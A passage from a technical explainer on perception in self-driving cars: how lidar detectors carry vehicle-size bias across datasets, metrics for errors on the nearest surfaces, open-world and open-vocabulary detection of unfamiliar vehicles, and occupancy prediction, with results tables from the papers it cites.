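| No correction | 45.2 / 11.9 | 51.9 / 13.1 |
| Output transformation | 86.1 / 16.2 | 64.0 / 3.9 |
| Statistical normalization | 84.6 / 53.3 | 82.1 / 48.7 |
| Few-shot fine-tuning | 87.4 / 70.9 | 81.0 / 67.0 |
| True sizes substituted | 90.3 / 77.1 | 86.1 / 78.2 |
| Trained on the test dataset | 90.1 / 85.3 | 88.0 / 82.5 |

Output transformation improved the boxes seen from above but barely improved the three-dimensional score, and lowered it on KITTI. Wang and colleagues explain that the detector already adjusts its boxes slightly for larger or smaller cars, so adding the full difference in size overshoots. Statistical normalization avoids this problem because the network learns a new relationship between the visible points and the box.

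Few-shot fine-tuning usually gave the best 3D detection results, probably because even ten scenes contain information about the new lidar and labelling habits as well as the cars. Detectors first trained on Lyft or Waymo and then fine-tuned on 20 labelled KITTI scenes matched one trained from scratch on 500. This is encouraging for developers trying to keep up with changing vehicles, since labelling 20 scenes takes little work. But so few scenes may not include any examples of an uncommon new vehicle.

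Correcting for average vehicle size helps only when that size differs between datasets. Wang and colleagues found that both size corrections gave smaller gains, and sometimes lowered the scores, when detectors were transferred between datasets recorded in the United States.

The averages in these tests came from the labels of the new dataset, which a developer wouldn't have before collecting and labelling data there. The researchers therefore repeated statistical normalization with the difference between German and American sales averages. These are the results for the KITTI-trained detector, again for easy cases:

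| Tested on | No correction | Sizes from sales data | Sizes from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft | 81.7 / 51.8 | 88.9 / 69.9 | 88.3 / 73.3 |
| nuScenes | 47.4 / 13.3 | 62.0 / 24.4 | 60.8 / 23.9 |
| Argoverse | 55.8 / 27.7 | 68.6 / 32.8 | 74.7 / 48.2 |
| Waymo | 45.2 / 11.9 | 66.7 / 22.8 | 84.6 / 53.3 |

Sales data worked almost as well as each dataset's own averages on Lyft and nuScenes, but much less well on Waymo. Width is a likely reason. American cars in the sales data were only 14 centimetres wider than German ones, whereas Waymo's boxes are 49 centimetres wider than KITTI's. Waymo's average box is also 18 centimetres wider than the average car sold in the United States. Differences between real cars can't explain all of that, so part of the gap probably comes from how annotators drew the boxes and which vehicles they included.

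A developer could use the same method to update a detector for newer cars. Based on T&E and Clean Cities' averages, updating from 2015's new cars to 2025's would mean adding 14 centimetres to the length, 5 to the width and 6 to the height. However, these averages cover only new cars. According to the same report, cars are retired at an average age of 20 years, so the cars on the road lag well behind the averages. The method also enlarges every car by the same amount, although part of the change comes from people buying more SUVs while small cars stay small.

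### Does a wrong size make driving less safe?

The detector found most of the cars despite its score of 11.9, so they would have been on the planner's list of objects. Whether their boxes were accurate enough for safe driving depends on where the errors were, which IoU doesn't measure.

In the earlier example of the German box inside the American car, suppose the self-driving car is approaching from behind, slightly to one side. If the box lines up with the American car's nearest corner, the planner has the correct position for the car's rear, and the missing 75 centimetres are at the front. If the box lines up with the farthest corner instead, the IoU is the same, but the car's rear is 75 centimetres closer than the planner's estimate.

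Zhang, Guan and colleagues argue that a detector should concentrate on the two sides nearest the sensor. The lidar has the most points there, and these are the surfaces that the car could hit. They propose measuring a gap, *G*, in metres, as the sum of three distances seen from above:

- from the nearest corner of the predicted box to the nearest corner of the true box
- from each of the two neighbouring predicted corners to the matching near edge of the true box.

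A surface score of 1/(1 + *G*) turns this into a number between 0 and 1. A combined score divides the ordinary IoU from above by 1 + *G*, so a box needs both a good outline and accurate near sides. The researchers then calculate average precision as usual, with a threshold of 0.7 for the surface score and 0.5 for the combined one. The German box would score as follows:

| Position of the German box | IoU from above | Gap (m) | Surface score | Combined score |
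|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest corners match | 0.79 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Centres match | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Farthest corners match | 0.79 | 1.65 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Only the first box passes. The ordinary test from above would accept all three.

A detector that misjudges a vehicle's length could still place the near side correctly, since it has data for that side. Wang and colleagues replaced the predicted sizes with true ones, but this can't show whether the near side was placed correctly, because a box of the right size can be misplaced by more than 80 centimetres along a 4.8-metre car and still have an IoU of 0.7.

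Zhang, Guan and colleagues directly measured accuracy on the near sides, using CenterPoint, a lidar detector that first locates each object's centre. On KITTI, its average precision for near surfaces was 56.8 after training on KITTI but 9.5 after training on Waymo. Moving to an unfamiliar dataset therefore made the detector less accurate on the near sides as well as the hidden ones.

The 9.5 depends heavily on how strict the test is, though. The standard test requires a surface score of 0.7, which allows a total gap of 43 centimetres. SECOND, another lidar detector trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, had an average precision of 10.9 on this test, 70.5 on a more lenient version that allows 86 centimetres, and 1.0 on a stricter one that allows 29. Most of its gaps therefore seem to lie between 43 and 86 centimetres. The gap is the sum of three distances, so the near side itself is probably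 off by a few tens of centimetres.

An error of that size matters little when a car is following another at speed, because at 50 kilometres an hour a car covers 37.5 centimetres in less than three hundredths of a second. It matters more when the car squeezes past a parked vehicle. The smaller clearance in Autoware's example settings was 20 centimetres, which the error could use up.

The hidden end of a vehicle can also matter, which weakens the argument for measuring only near surfaces. A car passing a parked truck needs to know where the truck ends before moving back in, and a car waiting for a long vehicle to clear a junction needs to know where that vehicle's rear is. The sensors usually see these parts better as the vehicles move, so the car can often correct a wrong estimate in time. But a planner that commits to a manoeuvre early has to rely on its initial estimate.

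If a detector trained on large cars draws an oversized box around a small one but gets its centre right, the box will extend too far towards the self-driving car. The planner will then leave more room than necessary. This is safer than leaving too little, but in narrow streets the car may brake for no reason or avoid a gap it could easily fit through.

### Training a detector on the near side

Zhang, Guan and colleagues also changed what the detector learns. Their first method, EdgeHead, is an extra stage that corrects boxes from an existing detector. It adjusts only the heading and the position of the nearest corner, and keeps the original detector's size estimate. Its loss function has no term for size, so EdgeHead can't learn the typical car size in the training data. During training, it turns the box to the true heading before measuring how far the corner has to move, because correcting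 the heading afterwards would shift the corner away again.

CornerPoint3D, a complete detector, goes further by replacing CenterPoint's search for object centres with a search for each object's nearest corner. It then estimates the rest of the box from that corner. Up to four boxes could share the corner, and two may remain even after excluding those for which it wouldn't be the nearest. To identify the right box, the detector also estimates the direction and distance from the corner to the centre.

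The table gives average precision on KITTI for cars of moderate difficulty. All the detectors except the last were trained on Waymo. "Random scaling" means randomly varying the sizes of the training cars so the network doesn't learn to rely on one typical size.

| | From above | 3D | Combined | Near surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 51.3 | 13.1 | 18.2 | 9.5 |
| CornerPoint3D | 47.5 | 8.4 | 20.0 | 11.6 |
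| CornerPoint3D + EdgeHead | 58.9 | 12.4 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| CornerPoint3D + EdgeHead + random scaling | 80.7 | 48.7 | 50.9 | 24.8 |
| CenterPoint + statistical normalization | 72.5 | 56.7 | 51.4 | 24.9 |
| CenterPoint + EdgeHead + statistical normalization | 77.8 | 63.5 | 59.8 | 30.1 |
| CenterPoint trained on KITTI | 84.4 | 73.6 | 72.8 | 56.8 |

By itself, CornerPoint3D was slightly better than CenterPoint at locating near surfaces but worse at locating whole boxes. Adding EdgeHead helped more. But CenterPoint with the 2020 size correction did about as well on near surfaces as CornerPoint3D with EdgeHead and random scaling, and adding EdgeHead to the corrected CenterPoint did better still. A developer who knows the average size of local cars should therefore use the size correction, whichever detector they choose. Random scaling is useful when the average size is unknown, for instance because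 the vehicles haven't reached the market yet.

The new detector did worse than CenterPoint on all four measures when Zhang, Guan and colleagues trained it on Waymo and tested it on nuScenes. Cars in the two datasets are similar in size, but nuScenes has far fewer lidar points, which the researchers consider a harder change to adapt to. Random scaling and statistical normalization also helped little or not at all, as expected if they mainly correct for size.

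### Do newer detectors still have the problem?

These results show that the size bias also affected detectors other than PointRCNN and PIXOR. When the detectors were trained on Waymo, three-dimensional scores on KITTI fell from 73.6 to 13.1 for CenterPoint and from 72.1 to 9.3 for SECOND. Wang and colleagues reported a similar fall for PointRCNN on moderate cases, from 68.9 to 13.2.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues published these figures in 2025, but they tested SECOND, from 2018, and CenterPoint, from 2021, so their results can't show how strong the bias is in the best detectors of 2026. There is reason to expect some of it to remain, because even a better network can't measure a surface that its sensors haven't reached. A network trained on far more varied traffic could recognise a pickup from its training data by its rear and infer the right length, but that wouldn't help with next year's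 longer version.

### Can countries stand in for years?

The experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Zhang, Guan and colleagues compare datasets from different places. Neither tests a detector as the cars in one place change over the years. Treating Germany and the United States as "before" and "after" is an analogy that probably exaggerates the effect of gradual growth.

At the European rate of 1.2 centimetres a year, new cars would need more than 60 years to lengthen by the 75 centimetres that separated German and American sales averages. The height difference would take about 50 years and the width difference just under 30. A detector will be out of service long before then, and a developer who regularly retrains it on new recordings would pick up much of the change. Moving between datasets also changes the lidar, the roads and the labelling rules, while vehicle growth in one city does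 not change them.

Averages can hide faster changes, however. Large American-style pickups are now sold in Europe, and sales rose by 20 per cent in 2024, according to ETSC. A European detector can therefore encounter an American-sized vehicle today, even though the average vehicle there is still smaller. For that one vehicle, at least, the comparison between countries is quite a good guide.

Researchers could test the effect of vehicle size directly by keeping the city, sensors and labelling rules the same and grouping the test vehicles by model year. For example, they could train a detector on cars built up to 2015 and compare its errors across later model years. Manufacturers' published dimensions would give the cars' true sizes, even where the sensors couldn't see one end. The researchers would also need to compare new cars with older cars of the same size, because a drop in accuracy could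 come from the new cars' unfamiliar shapes rather than their size.

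## Can a detector tell that a vehicle is of an unfamiliar kind?

A pickup longer than any in the training data is still a pickup, but a street sweeper or cargo tricycle may not fit any of the detector's classes. A closed-set detector either misses such a vehicle or labels it as something else.

Labelling an unfamiliar vehicle as a familiar kind can be harmless. If the detector labels a street sweeper "truck", the planner will give it as much room as a truck, which is about right because the sweeper is roughly that size and follows the road in the same way, only more slowly. Labelling a cargo tricycle "car" is riskier, because its predicted path will keep to the traffic lane when it could turn onto a cycle path.

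Detectors often give unfamiliar objects high confidence scores, so checking for low scores is not a reliable way to spot them. Joseph and colleagues cite a study by Dhamija and colleagues in which leading detectors put unknown objects into known classes, often with very high probability. These errors also reduce average precision (AP) on the known classes. Joseph and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a widely used camera detector, on images of known objects and then added an equal number of images of unknown ones. Its AP, averaged over the known classes, fell from 81.9 to 77.1.

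### A correct detection, perhaps by luck

Even when a detector finds an unfamiliar vehicle, it may do so for a bad reason. In *GBlobs*, Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2025) trained the lidar detector SECOND on German street scenes from KITTI and ran it on American ones from Waymo. In one scene, it drew a box with high confidence around an aerial work platform. The detection was correct, because Waymo's annotators label such machines as vehicles. But KITTI contains mainly small and mid-size European cars and, according to Malić and colleagues, nothing like an aerial work platform.

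Malić and colleagues suspect that the detector was reacting to lidar points at particular heights. Most lidar detectors take each point's coordinates, measured from a fixed origin, as input, so during training the network can learn where cars tend to be as well as what they look like. One scene can't confirm this, but another of their experiments shows that height matters. Datasets measure height from different reference points, and researchers normally correct for this before moving a detector between them. When Malić and colleagues left out the correction for a detector trained on nuScenes and tested on KITTI, its AP fell from 28.8 to 20.8 for cars and from 18.7 to 7.7 for pedestrians.

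Their method, GBlobs, hides absolute positions from the network. It divides the scan into small neighbourhoods and describes the *N* points in each by their covariance matrix:

Σ = (1/*N*) ∑ (*p*ᵢ − *μ*)(*p*ᵢ − *μ*)ᵀ

Here *p*ᵢ is the position of a point and *μ* is the average position of the points in the neighbourhood. The matrix shows whether the points form a flat sheet, a line or a clump, and it stays the same if the whole object moves. When SECOND was trained on KITTI with this input, its score on Waymo rose from 42.5 to 56.5, and its score on KITTI rose slightly.

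The GBlobs version did not detect the aerial work platform. In that scene, a car would have been better off with the biased detector, which at least reported the machine to the planner. But the same bias can produce boxes where the scan shows no object, as it did for a detector using ordinary coordinates on a slightly curved road in KITTI. To check whether a detector has really recognised an odd machine, a developer could shift the whole scan up by half a metre and see whether the box disappears.

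GBlobs is also relevant to the size errors in the previous section. With it, a detector trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI improved from 19.3 to 78.8 AP for cars, with no correction for the smaller size of KITTI's cars. The test required a 3D IoU of 0.7, so most boxes must have been about the right size. Absolute coordinates may therefore have been one reason detectors kept predicting American sizes for German cars.

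Vehicles far from the sensor, however, may return too few lidar points to show their shape. Later in 2025, Malić and colleagues entered GBlobs in a competition based on simulated scans, and found that it beat ordinary coordinates only up to about 28 metres. Their winning entry used GBlobs for the first 30 metres and a conventional detector beyond that. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres in two seconds, so it may have to start reacting to an unfamiliar vehicle while its lidar detector is still relying heavily on position.

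### Counting mistakes about unknown objects

In the first step of the open-world cycle, the detector marks unfamiliar objects as unknown. Joseph and colleagues tested whether detectors can do this by hiding labels. They divided the 80 COCO classes into four groups and trained first on 20 classes, including cars, buses, bicycles, motorcycles and trains. The other 60 counted as unknown. These included trucks, so the test has some relevance to driving.

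They scored mistakes about unknown objects in two ways. Absolute open-set error (A-OSE) counts the times a detector labels an unknown object as a known class. Wilderness Impact measures how much unknown objects reduce precision:

Wilderness Impact = (precision on known objects) / (precision with unknown objects added) − 1

Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes on images of known objects and 80 are right. After someone adds unknown objects to the test, the detector draws 20 more boxes around them, all labeled "car". Precision falls from 80/100 to 80/120, so the Wilderness Impact is 0.2.

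A detector that ignored every unknown object would score zero, the best possible result, on both measures, although ignoring a vehicle is usually the more dangerous mistake. Later researchers therefore added unknown recall, the share of unknown objects that the detector finds and labels "unknown". Early results were poor. *Open World DETR* (2022) reports unknown recall of 7.5, 6.2 and 5.7 per cent for OW-DETR, one of the first detectors designed for this task, as its list of known classes grew.

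Unknown recall can also mislead, because a detector can raise it by drawing "unknown" boxes everywhere. Precision would reveal this, but calculating it requires deciding what counts as an object. A letterbox probably counts, but it is less clear whether its door or a poster on its side does. *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) avoids the problem by counting only unknown objects that share a broader class, or super-class, with known ones. If the super-class is "vehicle", a detector trained on cars and buses should mark a tractor as unknown and ignore the letterbox. Researchers can then calculate AP for unknown objects too.

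*Open-set object detection* (2024) turns this idea into a benchmark. It uses photographs from the OpenImages collection that contain at least one vehicle or street sign and no indoor objects. Within each super-class, a class is known if it is in the more common half and has at least 60 examples. The rest are unknown, which gives 50 known and 113 unknown classes. Splitting by frequency imitates the real problem reasonably well, since developers are most likely to lack labels for rare vehicles.

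Montoya and colleagues keep dissimilar objects in their benchmark but label unknown objects as near, far or farther, according to how close they are in meaning to the known classes. They also separately count the two failures that matter for planning, which are overlooking an unknown object and assigning it to a known class.

### Finding objects of any class

A detector has to recognize something as an object before it can label it "unknown". Many methods use an objectness score, which estimates how likely a box is to contain an object of any class.

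Faster R-CNN already calculates an objectness score for each box it proposes. Joseph and colleagues used this score in their detector, ORE, to find unlabelled objects in the training images. If a box had a high score but didn't overlap any labelled object, ORE treated it as a probable unknown object during training. This partly counteracts standard training, which teaches a detector to treat anything unlabelled as background.

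ORE then trains the network to separate the classes. The network represents the contents of each box as a list of numbers, called features, and ORE stores the average features for each class, including "unknown". Training moves an object's features towards its own class average and away from any other average that is too close.

The network learns what an object looks like mostly from the labelled classes, so it may give a low objectness score to a machine that looks nothing like them. If it does, no later step can correct the error.

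### Confidence and energy

Once the detector has a box, it must decide whether the object inside belongs to a known class. It calculates a raw score *g* for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides each class's exp(*g*) by the sum of exp(*g*) over all classes. The simplest test marks the object as unknown if the highest probability is low.

Unfortunately, softmax discards information, because only the differences between the scores affect the result. ORE uses the free energy instead:

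*E* = −*T* log ∑ exp(*g*ᵢ / *T*)

The sum runs over the known classes, and *T* is a constant called the temperature. With *T* set to 1, two invented objects could score as follows for car, truck, bus and bicycle:

| Scores | Probabilities | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.11, 0.07 | −2.68 |
| 6, 5.5, 4.5, 4 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.11, 0.07 | −6.68 |

The two objects have identical probabilities, so a confidence test can't tell them apart. The object with the higher scores matches the known classes strongly but is hard to place among them, as a pickup might be. The other object matches no known class well, and its higher energy suggests that it is unknown.

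Joseph and colleagues measured the energies of known and unknown objects in a small validation set and fitted a curve to each group. ORE labels a new object "unknown" if its energy fits the unknown group's curve better. In the test with 20 known classes, ORE labelled 8,234 unknown objects as known, compared with 13,396 for Faster R-CNN and 12,064 for ORE without the energy step. A detector trained with labels for every class still made 7,080 such errors, so ORE removed most of the errors that better labels could have prevented.

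However, the validation set contained labelled examples of the unknown classes. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) reports that ORE also continued training on this set. It found that without this training, AP for the known classes fell from 58.5 to 54.0, and ORE labelled many known objects "unknown". Later comparisons usually leave out the energy step for this reason, and without it ORE's unknown recall is only 4.9 per cent. A developer preparing for machines that don't exist yet has no labelled examples of them to tune on, although examples of other rare objects might be an adequate substitute.

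### Reading the strength of the features

A detector's features may also help reveal unfamiliar objects. A network tends to respond more strongly to patterns it has learned, so the size of the features, or norm, tends to be larger for familiar things. Earlier research on classifying whole images found that the norm alone is unreliable because it ignores how many features are inactive. The Negative-Aware Norm corrects for this by adding up the features' absolute values and dividing by the number of positive features. For example, the features (4, 2, 0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) both add up to 6, but their Negative-Aware Norms are 3 and 1.5.

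Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, asked what this number measures in a detector, where most candidate boxes contain only background. They took Deformable DETR, an existing detector trained on COCO, and compared the scores of known objects, unknown objects and background. A good objectness score should put background far from unknown objects, and unknown objects close to known ones. These are the distances between the groups:

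| | Background to unknown | Unknown to known |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.126 | 0.405 |
| Negative-Aware Norm | 0.195 | 0.172 |
| Combined score | 0.538 | 0.109 |

Confidence hardly separates unknown objects from background. The norm does slightly better, but it is also high for tiny fragments and for boxes along the edge of the image. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to judge whether a box contains an object, using confidence, the norm, the box's size and its distance from the edge. Their system, NAN-SPOT, keeps the detector's class if confidence is high. If confidence is low but the classifier's score is high, it labels the object "unknown". It treats everything else as background.

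They tested NAN-SPOT on COCO-Open, a set of 890 images in which they had labelled 1,853 unknown objects by hand. Unknown recall here is an average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95:

| | AP, known classes | Unknown recall (%) | Unknown labelled as known |
|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 45.7 | 13.5 | 3,755 |
| CAT | 49.9 | 9.6 | 4,131 |
| PROB | 48.4 | 37.6 | 1,855 |
| HYP-OW | 48.6 | 37.5 | 881 |
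| NAN-SPOT | 49.3 | 39.2 | 308 |

(CAT's 4,131 errors exceed the number of unknown objects, so the last column must count boxes, with several around some objects.)

NAN-SPOT's clearest advantage is that it rarely gives an unknown object a known label. Its lead in recall is small, and the norm contributes little of it, since recall was 37.4 without the norm. The comparison is also somewhat unfair because NAN-SPOT's classifier learned from about 400 images in which annotators had labelled both known and unknown objects, and the usual open-world training doesn't include labels for unknown objects. But the classifier took only about a minute to train, compared with 140 to 476 GPU-hours for the other detectors. A company could add it to a detector it already uses, whereas the others would need a full round of training.

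COCO-Open also shows how much these scores depend on how thoroughly the images are labelled. It is a relabelled version of an older set, COCO-Mixed, which had 433 labelled unknown objects. On the older labels, NAN-SPOT had an unknown recall of 48.1 per cent and HYP-OW had 48.7 per cent. Both scored lower on the more thorough labels, so results from sparsely labelled images are probably too optimistic.

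### From "unknown" to "unknown vehicle"

As the Autoware settings showed, a bare "unknown" label is of limited use to the rest of the system. A broad class such as "unknown land vehicle" would help because it is enough to choose a motion model.

The same three researchers designed a detector called BOUND to provide such labels. In *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels*, Zhang and colleagues arrange the classes in a tree based on WordNet, with specific classes such as "truck" at the ends of the branches and broader ones such as "land vehicle" above them. For each class *c*, BOUND multiplies the network's score by the score of the class above it:

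final score = *y*(*c*) × *y*(parent of *c*)^*α*

If an excavator scores 0.8 for "land vehicle" and 0.3 for "truck", and *α* is 1, the final score for "truck" is only 0.24. BOUND then leaves the label at "land vehicle" and counts the object as unknown. The network learns a separate *α* for each class, because some classes resemble their parent less than others. A penguin, for example, looks less like a typical bird than a sparrow does.

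The training procedure matters as much as the tree. When a predicted box matches no labelled object, BOUND lowers the box's scores for specific classes but not for broader ones. The network therefore learns not to classify an unlabelled excavator as a truck or a car, but it isn't trained to reject it as a vehicle. BOUND also compares the unmatched box's broad-class score with those of the boxes matched to labelled objects in the same image. If the score is higher than the lowest of these, BOUND counts the box as a probable object when calculating the image's objectness loss.

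BOUND also divides a fixed amount of objectness among the boxes in an image, using a function called sparsemax. For scores of 3, 2.5 and 0.2, softmax would give 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Background boxes can therefore receive zero objectness, which concentrates training on the few boxes that look promising. Replacing sparsemax with softmax reduced unknown recall from 20.9 to 18.1 per cent, while turning off the relabelling of unmatched boxes reduced it only to 20.3.

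These figures come from the test by Joseph and colleagues with 20 known classes, in which PROB reached 19.4 per cent. BOUND put 29.9 per cent of the unknown objects it found under the right parent class, which works out to about 6 in every 100 of all unknown objects.

The result depends heavily on how researchers choose the known classes. When the test groups similar classes together, only about 5 per cent of the detected objects get the right parent, because the network has sometimes seen no examples of that parent. For example, a detector trained only on animals can't learn what "food" means. When Zhang and colleagues instead split the roughly 1,200 classes of the LVIS dataset at random, the share rose to 79.5 per cent with a three-level tree and 38.1 per cent with a five-level one. BOUND found 26.8 per cent of the unknown objects with the three-level tree, so it found and correctly placed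 about 21 of every 100 unknown objects.

Vehicles should be one of the easier cases, since any driving dataset contains thousands of examples for learning the parent class. A shallow tree may also be enough for a self-driving car. But a wrong parent class can be worse than none, because if the detector put a stationary delivery robot under "obstacle", the predictor might predict that it would never move.

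### Matching regions to words

Open-vocabulary detectors replace the fixed list of classes with phrases that a developer supplies, such as "bus" or "street sweeper". They build on vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from large collections of captioned images. Such a model converts an image into one list of numbers and a phrase into another, and training makes the lists similar when the image and phrase belong together. The detector then labels each region of an image with the phrase it matches best.

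CLIP learned from whole images, so it needs to be adapted to work on regions within an image. Zhang and colleagues describe two common approaches. One trains a detector to produce features for each region that match the vision-language model's text features. The other uses the vision-language model to give unlabelled objects provisional labels, then trains a detector on those labels.

Open-vocabulary detection makes it much cheaper to add a class. A developer who learns that a city has started using small electric street sweepers can type the words instead of paying for hundreds of labelled boxes. But someone has to know that the vehicle exists. If the prompts are only "car", "truck" and "bus", a cargo tricycle can only match one of those or nothing, just as with a closed-set detector. Zhang and colleagues therefore regard open-vocabulary detection as a different task from finding unknown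 objects without a description.

A general prompt such as "vehicle" might catch more unfamiliar machines, much as BOUND's broader classes do. In *2COOOL*, AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2025) hope that open-vocabulary detectors will recognise unlabelled road objects with little extra training. This hope is reasonable, but they present it as a direction for research and give no detection scores to support it.

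### Debris and animals are not new vehicles

COCO consists of everyday photographs, so a detector's score on it is weak evidence of how well it would work on roads. Researchers have also collected unusual driving scenes, but the unfamiliar objects in them are rarely vehicles.

CODA is a dataset of rare objects and situations on real roads. Zhang and colleagues ran four detectors on it and published three example scenes but no scores. NAN-SPOT marked road barriers and a small roadside structure as unknown. OW-DETR missed barriers and reported a train that wasn't there, while PROB ranked unknown objects so highly that clearly visible cars were left out of its top detections. These examples suggest that NAN-SPOT works on street scenes, but three pictures chosen by its designers are weak evidence, and none shows a new kind of vehicle.

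The COOOL benchmark has more than 200 dashcam videos, with common and uncommon hazards labeled in every frame. AlShami and colleagues list kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke among the uncommon ones. In the first COOOL challenge, held in early 2025, participants had to detect when the driver reacted to a hazard, identify the hazard and describe it in words.

The second challenge, 2COOOL, combined COOOL with two other collections, for a total of about 700 videos. Participants had to determine whether there was a hazard or accident, how long until it happened, what type it was, who was involved and how severe any crash was. A language model then turned these answers into a written report, which the organisers planned to grade with text-comparison software and human judges. Many of the hazards were familiar objects doing something dangerous, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.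 A report could also get full marks for describing "a vehicle blocking the lane" even if the system could not draw an accurate box around it.

This leaves very little evidence about unfamiliar vehicles in particular:

| Test | Unknown objects | Results for unfamiliar vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 20 known COCO classes | 60 everyday classes | trucks included, but not scored separately |
| COCO-Open | anything outside COCO's 80 classes | not scored separately |
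| BOUND's example images | excavator, spatula | excavator labelled "land vehicle" |
| GBlobs's example scene | aerial work platform | found with ordinary coordinates, missed with GBlobs |
| CODA examples | barriers, roadside structure | none |
| COOOL | animals, debris, smoke | none reported |

The two results that directly address this question each consist of a single picture. Average recall over all unknown objects doesn't show how well a detector finds unfamiliar vehicles, because a detector that finds most of them and misses most debris could have the same recall as one that does the reverse.

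### Are new vehicles the hardest to flag?

New vehicles usually resemble old ones, which is one reason to expect detectors to do poorly at recognizing them as unfamiliar. A delivery pod has wheels, lights and a windscreen-shaped front, so a detector may be far more likely to call it a van than to mark it as unknown. A kangaroo may be easier to mark as unknown because it looks different from everything in the list of road users.

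An unfamiliar object that resembles known ones is easier to find but harder to flag as unfamiliar. *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* argues that unknown objects should be easier to detect if they share a super-class with known ones, because they look alike. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that BOUND still missed many unknown objects, which they attribute to learning objectness from known classes, since this favours similar objects and often leaves distinctive ones unnoticed.

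But an object that resembles a known class is also easier to mistake for it. In the example images that Joseph and colleagues published, ORE labelled one giraffe "horse", though it correctly marked the other giraffes, the elephants and the zebras as unknown. Energy has the same limitation. Suppose the delivery pod scores 5 for truck and 1, 0.5 and 0 for the other classes, which gives it an energy of −5.04. A half-hidden ordinary car with the weak scores from the earlier example has a higher energy, −2.68, so any threshold that flagged the pod would also flag the car.

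A detector will probably include an unfamiliar vehicle in the list of objects it sends to the planner, but label it as a familiar kind. That is often good enough if the vehicle moves like the kind it resembles. The mislabeling is dangerous when the vehicle moves differently, as with an e-scooter whose standing rider looks like a pedestrian.

No score based on appearance will reliably catch these vehicles, but the tracker might. An object labelled "pedestrian" that has been travelling at 25 kilometres an hour for two seconds is clearly not walking, whatever its energy score or feature norm. Comparing an object's label with its measured movement would take little computation, but the software must keep the object's earlier positions when the label changes, which Uber's software did not do in the Tempe crash.

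### What if the model has already seen the "unknown" class?

A vision-language model trained on a large part of the internet has probably seen excavators, street sweepers and delivery robots, along with their names. If researchers remove these classes from a driving dataset and test whether the model can find them, they may be testing its memory of the training data. Zhang and colleagues raise a version of this concern when they describe the vocabulary that such models learn in pretraining as uncontrolled.

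Ordinary detectors have the same problem as vision-language models. Joseph and colleagues note that objects of many "unknown" classes appear, unlabeled, in their training images. BOUND starts from a network pretrained on unlabeled images, which could also include some of the classes later tested as unknown. In most of these experiments, "unknown" means that the detector had no label for the class, though it may well have seen hundreds of examples.

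For a company choosing a detector, prior exposure to a vehicle type is an advantage. A car that recognises a street sweeper because its training data included an old photograph from a website is no less safe than one that recognises it without any previous example. But a high score on excavators, which have existed for more than a century, is weak evidence of how the detector will handle a machine that first appears next year.

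A fairer test would use only vehicles that first appeared in public after the last date in the model's training data. Researchers would have to check for prototypes and publicity photographs, which often circulate long before a vehicle reaches the road. They would also need to know what data the model and any pretrained parts of it were trained on. They would have to repeat the test with newer vehicles each time the developer replaced the model, because the new model might have been trained on the earlier vehicles.

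## Can a car avoid an object it cannot name?

A car can often avoid hitting a strange machine even if its detector can't classify the machine as a van, a street sweeper or something new. The planner mainly needs the space the machine occupies and its direction of motion. The class matters when the car has to predict what the machine will do next or determine which traffic rules apply.

General obstacle detection means finding occupied space or moving matter without first deciding what it is. *TriO* (Sykora, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the self-driving company Waabi, argues that the most general requirement is to separate things that block the car's path, such as a child sitting on the street, from things it can drive over, such as a slope. Any list of classes leaves out some rare obstacles, even a list of text prompts for a vision-language model.

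A box can also describe a known object poorly. *Occ3D* (Tian, Jiang et al., 2023) gives the example of a construction vehicle whose mechanical arm sticks out from its body. A box around the whole machine includes a lot of empty air, while a box around the body leaves out the arm.

### Dividing space into cells

Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into small cells, and a network predicts whether each one is free or occupied. Tian and colleagues built two benchmarks for this task. The one based on nuScenes has 640,000 cells, each 40 centimetres wide, and reaches 40 metres from the car in each direction. The one based on Waymo's data has 1.3 billion cells, each 5 centimetres wide, and reaches 80 metres.

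Each occupied cell also has a class, and objects outside the class list count as "general objects". The labels include a third state, "unobserved", because a cell without lidar points may be empty or hidden behind a truck. *InfraOcc* (2026), a benchmark for roadside sensors, uses the same three states.

Some networks also predict motion. For any point in space, now or in the near future, TriO estimates the probability that something occupies the point, the probability that this is an obstacle and not the ground, and the velocity there. It doesn't use a fixed grid for its output.

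There are far too many cells for people to label by hand, as *Vision-based 3D occupancy prediction in autonomous driving* (2024) explains, so programs usually derive the labels from lidar recordings. The program that Tian and colleagues wrote works as follows:

1. It combines the points from many scans. Moving objects would leave a smear, so it cuts out the points inside each moving object's annotated or tracked box and lines them up separately.
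2. It gives each unlabelled point the most common class among its nearest labelled neighbours, and reconstructs surfaces to fill the remaining holes.
3. It traces a line from the sensor to each point. The cell that contains the point is occupied, the cells that the line crosses are free, and the rest are unobserved.
4. It compares the result with labelled camera images and removes cells that make an object look too big.

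Tian and colleagues checked the labels against hand-labelled image pixels. For vehicles, the IoU between the two was 5.9 per cent with the points from a single scan and 88.8 per cent with the whole procedure. For bicycles, the whole procedure reached only 66.4 per cent.

The boxes in step 1 can reintroduce the original class list. If nobody labelled a passing cargo tricycle and no tracker followed it, the program will presumably treat it as background and smear it along its path. The "general object" class should therefore work better for rubbish bins than for new vehicles.

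TriO's training labels avoid this problem because they don't depend on annotated boxes. The space between the sensor and the point where a laser pulse hit something counts as free, and a short stretch behind that point counts as occupied. Radar supplies the velocities, but only for movement towards or away from the sensor. To label obstacles, a program fits small planes to the ground and measures how far each lidar point lies above them. Where the lidar result is doubtful, the program can use depth and surface angles that another network estimates from camera images. Sykora and colleagues call the method unsupervised, but acknowledge that the depth network learned partly from human-annotated data.

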